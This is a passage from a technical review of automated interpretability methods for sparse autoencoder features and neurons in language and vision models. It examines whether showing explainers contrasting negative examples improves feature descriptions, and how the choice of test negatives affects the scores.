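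The scores therefore seem to reflect how well a description identifies its feature. The experiment cannot show whether the inactive snippets improved the descriptions, because every feature's prompt had the same design.

### Comparing the designs

The table summarises the designs whose details are public in the sources above.

| Pipeline | Source of negatives | Number shown | Instruction to the explainer | Reason stated |
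|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, ContrastiveExplainer | Non-activating passages closest in meaning to the activating ones | Up to 5, with up to 15 activating passages | Wording not in the documentation | Avoid labels for things that also occur where the feature is inactive |
| Glyph (Holland and colleagues) | Random patients with zero or near-zero activation | 20, with 20 highly activating patients | Describe the cohort in a way that does not fit many of the reference patients | Find what is specific to the feature, not what is common among patients |
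| AI-text detector (Dugan and colleagues) | A band of inactive documents | 2 of 10 in the published example | Explain what the feature activates on; no request to compare | None |
| Neuronpedia, *np_max-act* | None | 0 | Be concise | None |

The number of negatives matters most when they are random. If a wrong description fits one in 20 of the inactive inputs, two random negatives have a 10% chance of contradicting it, and 20 have a 64% chance. Delphi's five negatives could do better than Glyph's 20 if the search finds passages that contradict the wrong description, or worse if all five resemble the positives in the same way.

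EleutherAI works on very different data from Holland and colleagues, but both give much the same reason for adding negatives. This is good evidence that people who build these pipelines expect contrast to produce more specific descriptions and consider it worth the extra resources. But both rely on the elimination argument rather than a measured improvement, so their choice is only weak evidence that the descriptions are more accurate. Dugan and colleagues give no reason for their inactive band, so we can't be sure they meant it as a contrast.

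The scores from these pipelines also cannot show whether contrast improves descriptions, because the pipelines use different explainers, kinds of data and tests. Vague descriptions can score high if the test is easy. Measuring the effect of contrast requires running the same explainer on the same units with and without the negatives, then scoring both sets of descriptions on inputs that appeared in neither prompt.

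## Tests on language-model features, and how hard negatives change the score

Measuring whether contrast improves descriptions requires a scoring test with its own negative examples. The choice of these negatives can affect a score more than the quality of the description does. With random negatives, a description can be wrong about most of the passages it picks out and still score close to 100%.

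### How a broad description gets a high score

Suppose a feature activates in 1 of every 1,000 passages in a corpus, and its overly broad description fits that passage and 9 others. Only one in ten of the passages that fit activates the feature, so the description's precision across the corpus is 10%.

Suppose we test this description on 100 activating passages and 100 random non-activating ones, with a scorer that applies it perfectly. The scorer gets all the activating passages right. Each random negative has a 0.9% chance of fitting the description, so the scorer also gets about 99 of those right, for an expected accuracy of about 99.5%. There is a 40% chance that none of the negatives fits, in which case the description scores 100%.

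If every test negative is instead a passage that the description wrongly fits, the scorer accepts all 200 passages. Its accuracy is then 50%, no better than guessing, even though neither the description nor the scorer has changed.

Scoring with random negatives can also rank the worse of two descriptions higher. A narrower description that misses 10% of the activating passages but never fits a non-activating one would score 95%, less than the broad description. But in a corpus of a million passages, the narrow description would make 100 mistakes and the broad one 9,000.

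For a test with equal numbers of positives and negatives,

accuracy = (r + 1 − f) / 2

where r is the description's recall and f is the share of test negatives that it wrongly fits. If the negatives are random, precision across the corpus follows from the same numbers:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of passages that activate the feature, 0.001 in the example. With perfect recall, an f of 0.009 gives a precision of 10%, and an f of about 0.0001 gives 90%. The corresponding accuracies are 99.5% and 99.99%. A test with 100 random negatives is too small to measure this difference.

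Hard negatives can make a good description look bad. A third description that is wrong about only one passage in a million would have a precision of 99.9%, but it too would score 50% if all the test's negatives came from those rare passages. A score on hard negatives therefore measures whether the description separates the feature from one particular set of similar passages, not how often the description is wrong in ordinary text. Scores from two different sets are not comparable.

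### Negatives from neighbouring features

EleutherAI tried a harder test in 2024, motivated by feature splitting. When researchers train a larger SAE, a broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. A feature for months might become one for months in event announcements and another for months in financial reports. The description "months" would fit both. Texts that activate the second feature would show that this description is too broad for the first.

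The negatives were texts that strongly activated a feature's ten nearest neighbours, the features whose directions had the highest cosine similarity to its own. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. With these negatives, balanced accuracy on the detection test (the average of the accuracies on positives and negatives) fell from over 80% to about chance. It rose again when the negatives came from more distant neighbours.

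At chance level, the scorer accepts texts from neighbouring features about as often as it accepts the feature's own. Some of those texts may have been positives, since EleutherAI did not filter out texts that activate both features. But an extreme share of the negatives would have to be mislabelled to explain the whole result. If 40% of them activated the feature, a perfect description would still have a balanced accuracy of 80%. Many of the descriptions were probably too broad, although we cannot tell from this test how many.

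EleutherAI also tried a test that needs no negatives, in which a language model writes ten texts to match a description and the texts are checked for whether they activate the feature. A significant fraction of the 300 descriptions scored this way did not produce activating texts. EleutherAI could not tell whether these descriptions left out important context or the model wrote poor examples. *SAEExplainer* applies a similar test to the feature for the programming language Dart. Texts written from a new description, which names Dart and specific parts of its code such as "package:flutter", activated the feature strongly, unlike those written from the old label about web development.

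Generated texts can reveal that a description is too broad, but not that it is too narrow. For the "don't stop" feature, a model given the description "stop after don't" would write only texts that activate the feature, so the score would be perfect even though the description misses "won't stop".

### Random and hard negatives on eight models

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of random and hard test negatives, though it addresses a different problem. In many language models, a few activations are so large that a single direction accounts for most of the variation, 70% to 99.9% of it in the middle layers the paper studied. SAEs reconstruct this direction from different features in each training run. Delisle and Tan propose a "bypass", which removes the direction before training and adds it back to the SAE's output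 afterwards. They scored descriptions to see whether the bypass makes features easier to interpret.

For each feature, the explainer received up to ten of the strongest activating examples and five from each quarter of the activation range, but no negatives. It then wrote a one-sentence explanation. A second model predicted whether new examples would activate the feature. Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, each served in both roles.

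The standard test used up to 50 activating examples and 50 random inactive ones. The harder test replaced the inactive ones with examples that activate a feature with a similar direction but not the feature under study. This avoids the main problem with EleutherAI's test.

Delisle and Tan report AUROC, which is the probability that the scorer rates a random activating example above a random negative. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the average for 100 randomly chosen features from an ordinary SAE of each model.

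| Model studied | Qwen explains, random negatives | Qwen explains, hard negatives | Mistral explains, random negatives | Mistral explains, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
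| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma 2 2b | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma 2 9b | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |

Hard negatives lower every score by 0.04 to 0.16. The average falls from 0.79 to 0.68 with Qwen as the explainer, and from 0.76 to 0.68 with Mistral. A score of 0.68 means the scorer rates a similar but inactive example above an activating one about a third of the time.

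The two pairings of explainer and scorer differ by about 0.035 on random negatives and hardly at all on hard ones. Someone choosing between them might prefer Qwen as explainer after testing on random negatives but have no preference after testing on hard ones.

The choice of test negatives also affects whether the bypass appears to help. Delisle and Tan scored the 100 most important features of each model, those whose removal most damages the model's predictions. With Mistral as explainer and random negatives, the bypass raised the score of these features from 0.67 to 0.72 on GPT-2 and from 0.59 to 0.70 on Qwen-2.5-7B. With hard negatives, it changed the score by no more than 0.01 on either model. With Qwen as explainer, however, the bypass improved the scores on both models with both kinds of negatives. Delisle and Tan give confidence intervals only for random negatives, so the small differences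 on hard negatives may be noise.

The score was lower with hard negatives than with random ones in 63 of 64 comparisons, which covered all models, explainers, SAEs and groups of features. The exception was the most important features of Qwen-2.5-7B, in the ordinary SAE and with Mistral as explainer, which scored 0.59 on random negatives and 0.63 on hard ones.

These drops are much smaller than the one EleutherAI found, and one possible reason is dictionary size. Delisle and Tan's SAE for GPT-2 has 3,072 features, while EleutherAI used one with about 132,000. In a small dictionary, a feature's nearest neighbour is likely to be less similar to it, which makes the negatives easier. The two tests also used different measures, and only Delisle and Tan filtered their negatives.

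Even after filtering, some negatives may be borderline examples, because Delisle and Tan's SAEs, like Glyph's, keep only the highest activations (here 64 per token) and set the rest to zero. The test may therefore count a reasonable prediction on one of these examples as an error.

All these descriptions are positive-only explanations, and the tables show that they often fail to separate a feature from its neighbours. A contrastive prompt is meant to correct this weakness, but the results do not show that it would, because some of the errors may come from the scorer or from features that no single sentence can describe accurately.

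### High scores from partly random autoencoders

If random negatives make a test too easy, features that an SAE has barely learned might also score well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on a test of their feature descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

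An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature activates, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. In the "frozen decoder" version, the directions stay at their random initial values. In the "soft-frozen" version, they can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those initial values. In the "frozen encoder" version, the encoder's weights are random, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

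For the interpretability test, the researchers randomly chose 200 features from each SAE. Following Paulo and colleagues, they gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of each feature's strongest activating texts and asked for a short description. A second copy of the model then sorted 50 activating texts and 50 random non-activating ones. The soft-frozen version of BatchTopK, a common type of SAE, scored 0.88, and the fully trained version scored 0.90. The researchers ran this test only once per SAE, so this small difference may not be reliable.

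Some of the descriptions look quite convincing, such as "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines" for a feature from one of the partly random SAEs. But random texts seldom mention deadlines, so the feature could respond to only a small part of what the description covers and still score well.

The high scores may be correct rather than a sign that the test is too easy. A soft-frozen SAE's directions can turn by up to 37 degrees from their starting points, and its encoder trains without restriction, so its features may respond to real patterns in the text. The frozen encoder is a stricter check because, apart from the threshold, what each feature responds to is set at random and stays fixed. Only about 30% of the features in its BatchTopK version scored above 0.7, so the test distinguishes some poor SAEs from good ones.

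Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general. As evidence, they tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. In the more realistic of two settings, the SAEs explained 71% of the variation in the data, but three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited the metrics in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. It found two of them unfit for use and the others noisier and less effective at distinguishing between SAEs than researchers had assumed.

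Korznikov and colleagues did not use hard negatives, so we don't know whether these would widen the gap between trained and partly random SAEs. If heavily constrained SAEs lose only two or three points on a test with random negatives, a two-point gain from a contrastive prompt on the same test is weak evidence that the prompt improves descriptions. The prompt may also make descriptions more precise in ways that the test cannot detect, even if the score does not rise.

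### A method built around close negatives

Automatic descriptions of features tend to be too broad and to overlook that a feature can have several triggers. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) address both problems in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. For the first, they use similarity search to find close negatives.

For the second, they replace the usual single sentence with a structured description made of components. For example, a feature that activates on both month names and knitting terms could have a component for each. Their explainer also refines its descriptions over several rounds, organised as a tree. A tree search generally lets a program try several revisions of a description and continue from the best ones, so a single bad revision does less harm.

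Ma and colleagues report that the structured format and the tree-based explainer improve descriptions, and that testing with close negatives exposes biases in existing methods. They also used their method to study how the complexity of features and the number of meanings they have change from layer to layer.

This is the work on text features closest to contrastive explanation, but its stated results don't isolate the effect of contrast. The abstract attributes the better descriptions to the format and the explainer, and presents the close negatives as a way to evaluate those descriptions. Even if the explainer is also given negatives while it revises, a gain over an older method could come from the format, the repeated revision or the negatives.

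*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, tests features that supposedly represent reasoning. A language model writes texts that involve no reasoning but might activate the feature, and texts that involve reasoning but might not activate it. This paper also tests existing interpretations rather than comparing prompts.

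None of the studies above has the same explainer describe the same text features both from positives alone and with negatives added, and such a study is hard to find. The evidence that contrast improves descriptions of text features is therefore indirect. Descriptions written without negatives do worse on hard negatives, and the elimination argument gives a reason to expect that showing the explainer some hard negatives would help. A direct test should be easy to run, since Delphi already includes explainers with and without contrast.

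### When the prompt and the test share their negatives

Such a comparison could easily mislead if the explainer and the scorer used the same kind of negative. For example, if all the activating texts for the "don't stop" feature encourage someone, an explainer given only those texts might produce the explanation "encouragement to keep going". If it were also given negatives with a similar meaning, it might produce "the word stop" instead.

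Neither description is right. The table shows how each would score with three kinds of test negatives, again assuming a perfect scorer. The negatives with a similar meaning don't contain "stop", and the negatives with the same word are phrases such as "the bus stop".

| Description | Random negatives | Negatives with a similar meaning | Negatives with the same word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "encouragement to keep going" (positives only) | Nearly 100% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
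| "the word stop" (contrastive) | Nearly 100% | 100% | 50% |
| "stop after don't or won't" (correct) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the test's negatives are chosen by meaning, as the prompt's were, contrast seems to double the score from 50% to 100%. It seems to halve the score when the negatives share a word, and to make no difference when they are random. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could reach any of these three conclusions about the same pair of descriptions, depending on the test.

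The similar-meaning test is circular even if no passage appears in both the prompt and the test. The prompt's negatives led the explainer to write a description that excludes texts of their kind, and the description then scored higher for excluding more of them in the test. Reusing the same passages would make the problem worse, because the explainer could then fit its description to accidental details of the test examples.

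A good score on such a test shows that "the word stop" works well for distinguishing texts that activate the feature from other texts about perseverance, but not that the description is accurate across the corpus, where most uses of "stop" may have nothing to do with the feature.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would split the corpus into two pools, one for writing descriptions and one for scoring them. The split should be by document, because passages from the same document may share accidental details. Delisle and Tan did this with Wikipedia articles, using about 500,000 tokens each for the descriptions and the tests.

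The same explainer would then describe each feature from the same positives, once without negatives, once with random negatives and once with hard ones. A fourth prompt should contain extra positives instead of negatives. Otherwise, an improvement might come from the larger number of examples rather than from the contrast.

The test negatives should come from several kinds of search, including at least one that was not used to build the prompt. If the prompt's negatives were chosen for their similarity in meaning to the positives, the test should also include texts that share important words with the positives and texts that activate neighbouring features. Researchers should report the score for each kind separately, because an average would hide the pattern in the table above. They should also report recall, since a contrastive prompt could raise precision by making the description too narrow.

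The negatives should all have zero activation throughout. If some activate the feature weakly, the explainer may describe only the strong activations. Weakly activating texts can look quite different from strongly activating ones. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B five texts that all activated the same feature and asked it to find the odd one out. When four texts came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest tenth, the model found the weak one 51% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

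Researchers could measure precision directly by running the scorer over ordinary text and checking whether the passages it accepts activate the feature. For the broad description at the start of this section, the scorer would have to process about 10,000 passages to find 100 that fit, and only about 10 of those 100 would activate the feature. Doing this for every feature would take a lot of compute, but testing a sample of features would show whether better scores on hard negatives mean better precision in the corpus.

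A low score may still come from a poor description, a scorer that misapplied it, or a feature with no clear pattern to describe. Paulo and Belrose argue that ordinary scores do not separate these causes, and propose testing the feature without any description. In their main test, an evaluator sees five texts, four of which activate the feature, and has to find the one that does not. People succeeded 64% of the time on 105 features, and 78% of the time when the activating texts came from the strongest tenth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for individual features agreed well with the human scores (rank correlation 0.83).

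The intruders in that test activate other features, but the researchers did not choose them for resembling the positives. A version with hard negatives could help explain why a description fails. If an evaluator can pick out a hard negative by comparing it with activating texts, but a scorer with only the description cannot, the description probably leaves something out. If the evaluator cannot find it either, the texts may not show the difference clearly enough for any explainer to describe it.

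## Experiments that give the same explainer images with and without contrast

Bouanani and colleagues directly compared explanations made with and without contrasting images, a comparison that is missing for text features. They gave the same vision-language models the same activating images, once alone and once with similar images on which the unit was off or only weakly active. They built on FALCON, an earlier method that also used both kinds of image but labelled each kind separately.

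### FALCON and the deletion of shared words

*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced FALCON, a method for labeling features of image models without human annotators. It relies on CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar embeddings.

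FALCON takes the images that activate a feature most strongly and crops each one to the region responsible. For each crop, it finds the five best-fitting captions in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. It then gives each word in these captions a score for each image, which is the similarity between the image and the best-fitting caption that contains the word, or zero if no caption does. FALCON averages each word's scores over the images and keeps the words that average above about 0.08.

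One feature activates on komondors, a breed of large white dog with a mop-like coat. The top words were "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). The most specific words scored lowest, probably because fewer captions contain them.

FALCON next finds images on which this feature is below its average but the model's other features have similar values to those for the komondor images. It captions these images too and deletes every label that the two sets share. This removes "white" and "dog" and leaves "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded".

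The deletion does no harm here because "komondor" already implies a dog. Without "komondor", the remaining labels could describe a rug. Deleting whole labels is crude because it ignores how much better a label fits the positives than the negatives. If FALCON uses the same cut-off for both sets, a word that scores 0.37 on the positives and 0.09 on the negatives is deleted. Bouanani and colleagues object that such a word may be partly relevant, and that the remaining labels may be less accurate without it.

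Kalibhat and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose the best of three explanations for each of 115 features. The workers chose FALCON's explanation 86% of the time and MILAN's, a caption generated from the activating images, 13% of the time. They almost never chose Network Dissection's, which comes from a fixed set of labels. But the workers saw both the activating and the contrasting images and had to pick the words that described only the activating ones, which favours a method like FALCON that deletes words shared by both sets. They also never compared FALCON's labels with and without this deletion, so the study cannot show how much the contrast contributed.

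A later test was much less favourable to FALCON. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) used an image generator to make pictures from each description and measured whether the neuron responded more to these than to ordinary photographs. For neurons in ResNet-18, an image classifier, FALCON's descriptions often did little better than random ones. The test may have put FALCON at a disadvantage because it used 50 randomly chosen neurons from each layer, whereas Kalibhat and colleagues claim to explain a single feature only if it activates strongly on more than ten images. In the seven models they examined, between 0.7% and 26% of the features met this condition, and some of those still had no recognisable theme.

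### One grid or two

Bouanani and colleagues dropped FALCON's restriction to certain features and put both sets of images into the prompt. Each activating image gets its own negative. If φ(x) is the CLIP embedding of an image x, a(x) is the unit's activation on it and μ is the unit's mean activation, the negative for a positive image x⁺ is the image x that maximises

⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x)⟩, subject to a(x) < μ

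where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. In words, it is the nearest image in CLIP's space on which the unit is less active than usual. An SAE feature that is off on nearly every image has a mean close to zero, so its negatives are almost inactive. For a feature that is often active, the threshold is looser.

The first experiment tested only the wording of candidate labels. The researchers trained an SAE with 30,000 features on a CLIP model's activations for images from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They selected the 200 features with the highest average activation. As explainers, they tried six open vision-language models from the InternVL3 and InternVL3.5 families, with 8 to 38 billion parameters.

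The positive-only prompt gave the explainer a 3×3 grid of the nine images that activate the feature most, with instructions to name three visual concepts that all of them share, in at most four words each. The contrastive prompt added a second 3×3 grid of the paired negatives, with instructions to name three concepts present in all images of the first grid and absent from the second. Both prompts used the same word limit, output format and sample answers.

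Each run produced 600 labels, three for each of 200 features. On average, 390 of them were distinct with the positive-only prompt and 529 with the contrastive prompt. The average label length rose from 10.7 to 13.1 characters. The explainers evidently gave many features the same short, general labels, and did so less often when they saw negatives. For example, the top images for one feature show women in various settings, and its negatives show mostly men. The positive-only labels for this feature included broad ones about human activity, whereas the contrastive labels were about women.

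More varied labels can still be wrong, so Bouanani and colleagues also measured how close each label was to the images in CLIP's embedding space. Contrast raised the labels' similarity to the positives by 1.0% and lowered their similarity to the negatives by 0.6%. Both changes are small, and the second comparison is partly circular because the explainer had seen those negatives and was told to avoid what they show.

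### Scoring labels on new images

The strongest evidence from this experiment comes from the simulation correlation score, which uses images that the explainer never saw. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) adapted this score from OpenAI's simulation score for text. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, estimates how well the label fits each new image, replacing the language model that predicts activations in OpenAI's version.

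Suppose the carton neuron has activations of 8, 6, 0 and 0 on four new images: a cat in a carton, an empty carton, a cat on a sofa and a lawn. If SigLIP's estimates for "carton", rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, their correlation with the activations is 0.99. For "cat", the estimates might be 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a correlation of only 0.14. The correlations differ because the two labels get very different estimates on the empty carton and the cat on the sofa. A large sample of ordinary photographs should contain some images of each kind.

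Oikarinen and Weng argue that the explainer and the scorer should be different models, because a single model could misunderstand a word the same way in both roles and give its own wrong label a high score. Bouanani and colleagues followed this advice, as did *LINE* (2026), which describes another method for labelling neurons in image models. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) provides some independent support for using correlation. It ran sanity tests with missing and extra labels on 18 measures and recommends five, including correlation.

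The contrastive prompt significantly improved this score for five of the six explainers. The largest gain, over 18%, was for InternVL3 with 38 billion parameters. Bouanani and colleagues suggest that more capable models benefit more from contrast. This is plausible, but six models are too few to establish a trend.

This result is better evidence for contrastive prompts than any available for text features. The explainer, the features and the positives were the same in both conditions, and the test images were not selected to match the prompt's negatives. But the contrastive prompt contained 18 images and the other only nine. The researchers did not try a prompt with 18 positives, so some of the gain could come from seeing more images. They also did not try random negatives, which might have produced some of the gain. The contrastive prompt also had a different instruction, and asking for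 distinctive concepts might produce more specific labels even with poor negatives.

### Subtracting what the negatives share

Many labelling methods choose a label from a fixed list instead of writing one. SemanticLens, for example, averages the CLIP embeddings of a unit's top images and picks the label whose embedding is closest to this average. If most of the images show cats in cartons, the average will be close to the embedding of "cat". Bouanani and colleagues adapted SemanticLens to use negatives, calling the result Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP).

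Let p be the embedding of an activating image and n the embedding of its negative, both scaled to length 1. CSP replaces p with

v = p − γ⟨p, n⟩n

The dot product ⟨p, n⟩ measures how far p points in the direction of n, so ⟨p, n⟩n is the part of p that lies along n. CSP removes a fraction γ of that part, where γ is between 0 and 1. It then sums the results over all pairs, giving more weight to images that activate the unit more strongly, and chooses the label whose embedding has the largest dot product with the sum.

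A simple model shows why this can help. Suppose the embedding of an activating image is a mixture

p = αc + βf

where c is the direction of the true concept (carton) and f is the direction of something that tends to occur with it (cat). An ideal negative shows only the cat, so n = f. Then ⟨p, n⟩ = α⟨c, f⟩ + β, and substituting this into the formula gives

v = αc + (1 − γ)βf − γα⟨c, f⟩f

The published version omits the α in the last term. The first term is the concept, which we want to keep. The second is what remains of the cat, and it falls to zero as γ rises to 1. The third is the part of the concept that the subtraction unintentionally removes if the concept and the distraction point in partly the same direction, and it grows with γ.

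For a numerical example, let the embeddings of "carton" and "cat" be at right angles, which makes the third term zero. Let p = 0.6c + 0.8f, so the cat dominates the picture. A third label, "cat in a carton", has an embedding halfway between the other two. The table gives each label's dot product with v.

| Label | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| "carton" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
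| "cat in a carton" | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Without subtraction, "cat in a carton" ranks first, or "cat" if the list contains only the two simple labels. Half the subtraction is enough to put "carton" ahead of "cat", but only the full subtraction puts it ahead of "cat in a carton". That result is right if the neuron responds to cartons, but wrong if it responds only when both the cat and the carton are present. The embeddings are the same in both cases, so no fixed value of γ is right for every unit.

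FALCON either keeps a label or discards it, whereas CSP takes away only part of the score of a label that the negatives share. CSP also removes only the part of p that overlaps with n. Bouanani and colleagues compared it with two simpler ways of using the same negatives, subtracting their average embedding or subtracting each label's similarity to that average. Both did worse than CSP on every measure in the study.

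### Separating the projection from the prompt

In the second experiment, negatives could help both when the explainer wrote candidate labels and when CSP chose among them. Bouanani and colleagues varied the two steps independently. They used 200 units from each of four sources: two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and two SAEs of different types on a CLIP model. The basic label list was the class names in ImageNet-21k, a large labelled image collection. They extended this list with labels that the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3 had written either from positives alone or with the contrastive prompt.

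Their main measure was the unit's average activation on images generated from the chosen label, as a percentage of its highest activation on real images. It builds on a test by Kopf and colleagues, who had checked their approach on neurons with a known meaning. When the label was correct, the neurons' activations separated generated from ordinary images almost perfectly (AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99), while random labels scored slightly below 0.5.

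The table compares SemanticLens, which uses no negatives, with CSP at γ = 1. Each value is an average over the four sources, calculated from the published results.

| Method of choosing the label | Class names only | With labels from positives | With labels from contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 35.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 |
| CSP | 40.9 | 43.9 | 45.0 |

Projection adds about five percentage points in every column. CSP also weights the images differently from SemanticLens, but the weighting explains little of the gain. Raising only γ, from 0.1 to 1, increased the score from 28.6 to 34.4 for ResNet-50 and from 52.6 to 57.2 for one of the SAEs.

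Most of the improvement over the class names came from having a vision-language model suggest labels at all, and showing it negatives contributed only about a fifth of the total. Across all the methods of choosing a label, including two that the table leaves out, the average rose from 38.3% with the class names to 41.4% with labels from positives alone and 42.3% with labels from the contrastive prompt. These are relative gains of 8.01% and 10.26% over the class names.

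For CSP, the further gain from contrastive labels was statistically significant but uneven. It was about two points for ResNet-50 and for the SAE that keeps only the highest activations, and less than 0.3 points for the other two sources. Some combinations got worse. For ResNet-101, Oikarinen and Weng's Linear Explanations method fell from 38.5 with positive-only labels to 36.9 with contrastive ones.

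New labels help only if the method chooses them, and methods differ in which labels they choose. One ResNet-101 neuron responds to scenes with many trees. With positive-only labels on the list, CSP chose "cedar_of_lebanon", and generated images of cedars activated the neuron at 7% of its maximum. The contrastive prompt added "natural_forest_setting", whose images reached 25%, but only CSP with full projection chose it. SemanticLens kept "outdoor_scene" (13%), and Linear Explanations moved from "cliff" (2%) to "mountain_scenery" (5%).

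Projection can also find a better label from the basic list. In one SAE, almost all the top images for a feature contained a spider, and other methods chose "spider" or "garden_spider". The negatives were insects and arachnids without webs, and CSP chose "spider_web". One of the top images shows a web with no spider, which supports this choice.

The measure based on generated images, like EleutherAI's test with generated texts, cannot detect when a label is too narrow, such as "cat in a carton" for the carton neuron. Contrast tends to make labels more specific, so this measure is likely to make contrast look better than it is.

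The simulation correlation score can penalise narrow labels, because it covers ordinary images that activate the unit but do not fit the label. The differences on this score were small. CSP averaged 0.242 with class names, 0.253 with positive-only labels and 0.257 with contrastive ones, while SemanticLens averaged 0.233 with class names. Linear Explanations scored highest throughout, at about 0.28. It describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts and fits the weights to the whole range of activations, which is close to what the score measures. These correlations are all low, so even the best labels predict only a small part of how activation varies across photographs.

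### Elephants and skin lesions

The side effect of the CSP formula can produce strange labels. One SAE feature responds to elephants, and methods without negatives correctly labelled it "elephant". Its negatives showed other animals from the same habitat, and CSP with full projection labelled it "elephant_tree", the name of a plant.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the embedding of "elephant" has 0.8 in a direction common to all animals and 0.6 in a direction specific to elephants. "Elephant_tree" has 0.8 in the elephant-specific direction, because of its name, and 0.6 in a direction for plants. If the positives are elephants and the negatives are other animals, full projection removes the animal direction and leaves only the 0.6 in the elephant-specific direction. The label "elephant" then scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, lower than "elephant_tree" at 0.6 ×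 0.8 = 0.48. With γ = 0.5, half the animal component remains, and the correct label, "elephant", scores 0.68, while "elephant_tree" still scores 0.48.

Bouanani and colleagues found the same pattern with the real feature, where γ = 0.5 gave "african_elephant". This is the over-projection error, because the negatives were all animals and being an animal is part of being an elephant.

Over-projection was more serious on medical images. The researchers trained an SAE on a CLIP model specialised in skin lesions, using about 25,000 close-up photographs from the ISIC 2019 collection. They tested 64 features, with 16 positives and 16 negatives each. The basic list had only eight labels, all diagnoses. GPT-5.2 wrote the additional labels because InternVL's were too general and not medical. No suitable image generator was available, so they measured only the simulation correlation score, using the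 dermatology model DermLIP as the scorer.

| Method | Diagnoses only | With labels from positives | With labels from contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| SemanticLens | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Linear Explanations | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| CSP, γ = 1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| CSP, γ = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Full projection scored worst when the choices were limited to the diagnoses. The positives and negatives had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, because the model gives close-ups of skin similar embeddings. At that similarity, full projection leaves a vector only √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28 times as long as the original. The projection removes most of the useful information, and accidental differences between the two photographs make up more of what remains.

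Halving the subtraction raised the score in every column, but when the list of labels contained only the diagnoses, the score was still slightly lower than with no subtraction. No value of γ from 0.1 to 1 beat SemanticLens on that list. Many of the negatives probably had the same diagnosis as their positives. If so, subtraction left a detail that none of the eight labels described.

The contrastive prompt did better here than on everyday images. Every method scored at least as high with the contrastive labels as with the positive-only ones, and most improved clearly. For one feature, all the methods chose "hair shafts present" from the positive-only labels, but CSP and SemanticLens chose the more specific "dense scalp hairs" from the contrastive ones. For another feature, several methods chose "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the photographs were taken. The negatives were photographs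 of the same kind, and only CSP chose "longitudinal nail streaks" instead.

Bouanani and colleagues report that positive-only labels improve on the diagnoses by 13% on average, and contrastive labels by 35%. Both figures average each method's relative gain, so CSP's low starting score inflates them. For the other three methods, positive-only labels lowered the score by about 5% on average and contrastive labels raised it by about 16%. With only 64 features, the standard error of each score is 0.02 to 0.03, as large as many of the differences in the table.

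Someone labelling a new model would have to choose γ without knowing the right answers. On everyday images the best values were 0.9 and 1, and on skin images with added labels they were 0.4 and 0.5. High similarity between positives and negatives might be a warning, since at a value like 0.96 full projection will remove nearly everything. Bouanani and colleagues suggest tuning γ on held-out data but do not yet have a principled method.

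In the skin experiment, a CLIP model computed the activations, GPT-5.2 wrote the labels, and DermLIP scored them. If these models make the same mistake about what nail streaks look like, a wrong label could score well. No dermatologist rated the labels, and no people judged the labels in the experiments on everyday images either. Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that a label can score well and still make little sense to a person.

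### Weak activations and rarely active units

All these experiments used the units with the highest average activation. The prompt test used 200 of 30,000 SAE features. These units are active often or strongly, so clear positives are easy to find. A feature that activates on only a few photographs might not have nine good positives to fill a grid, and contrast could help it more or less than it helped these 200.

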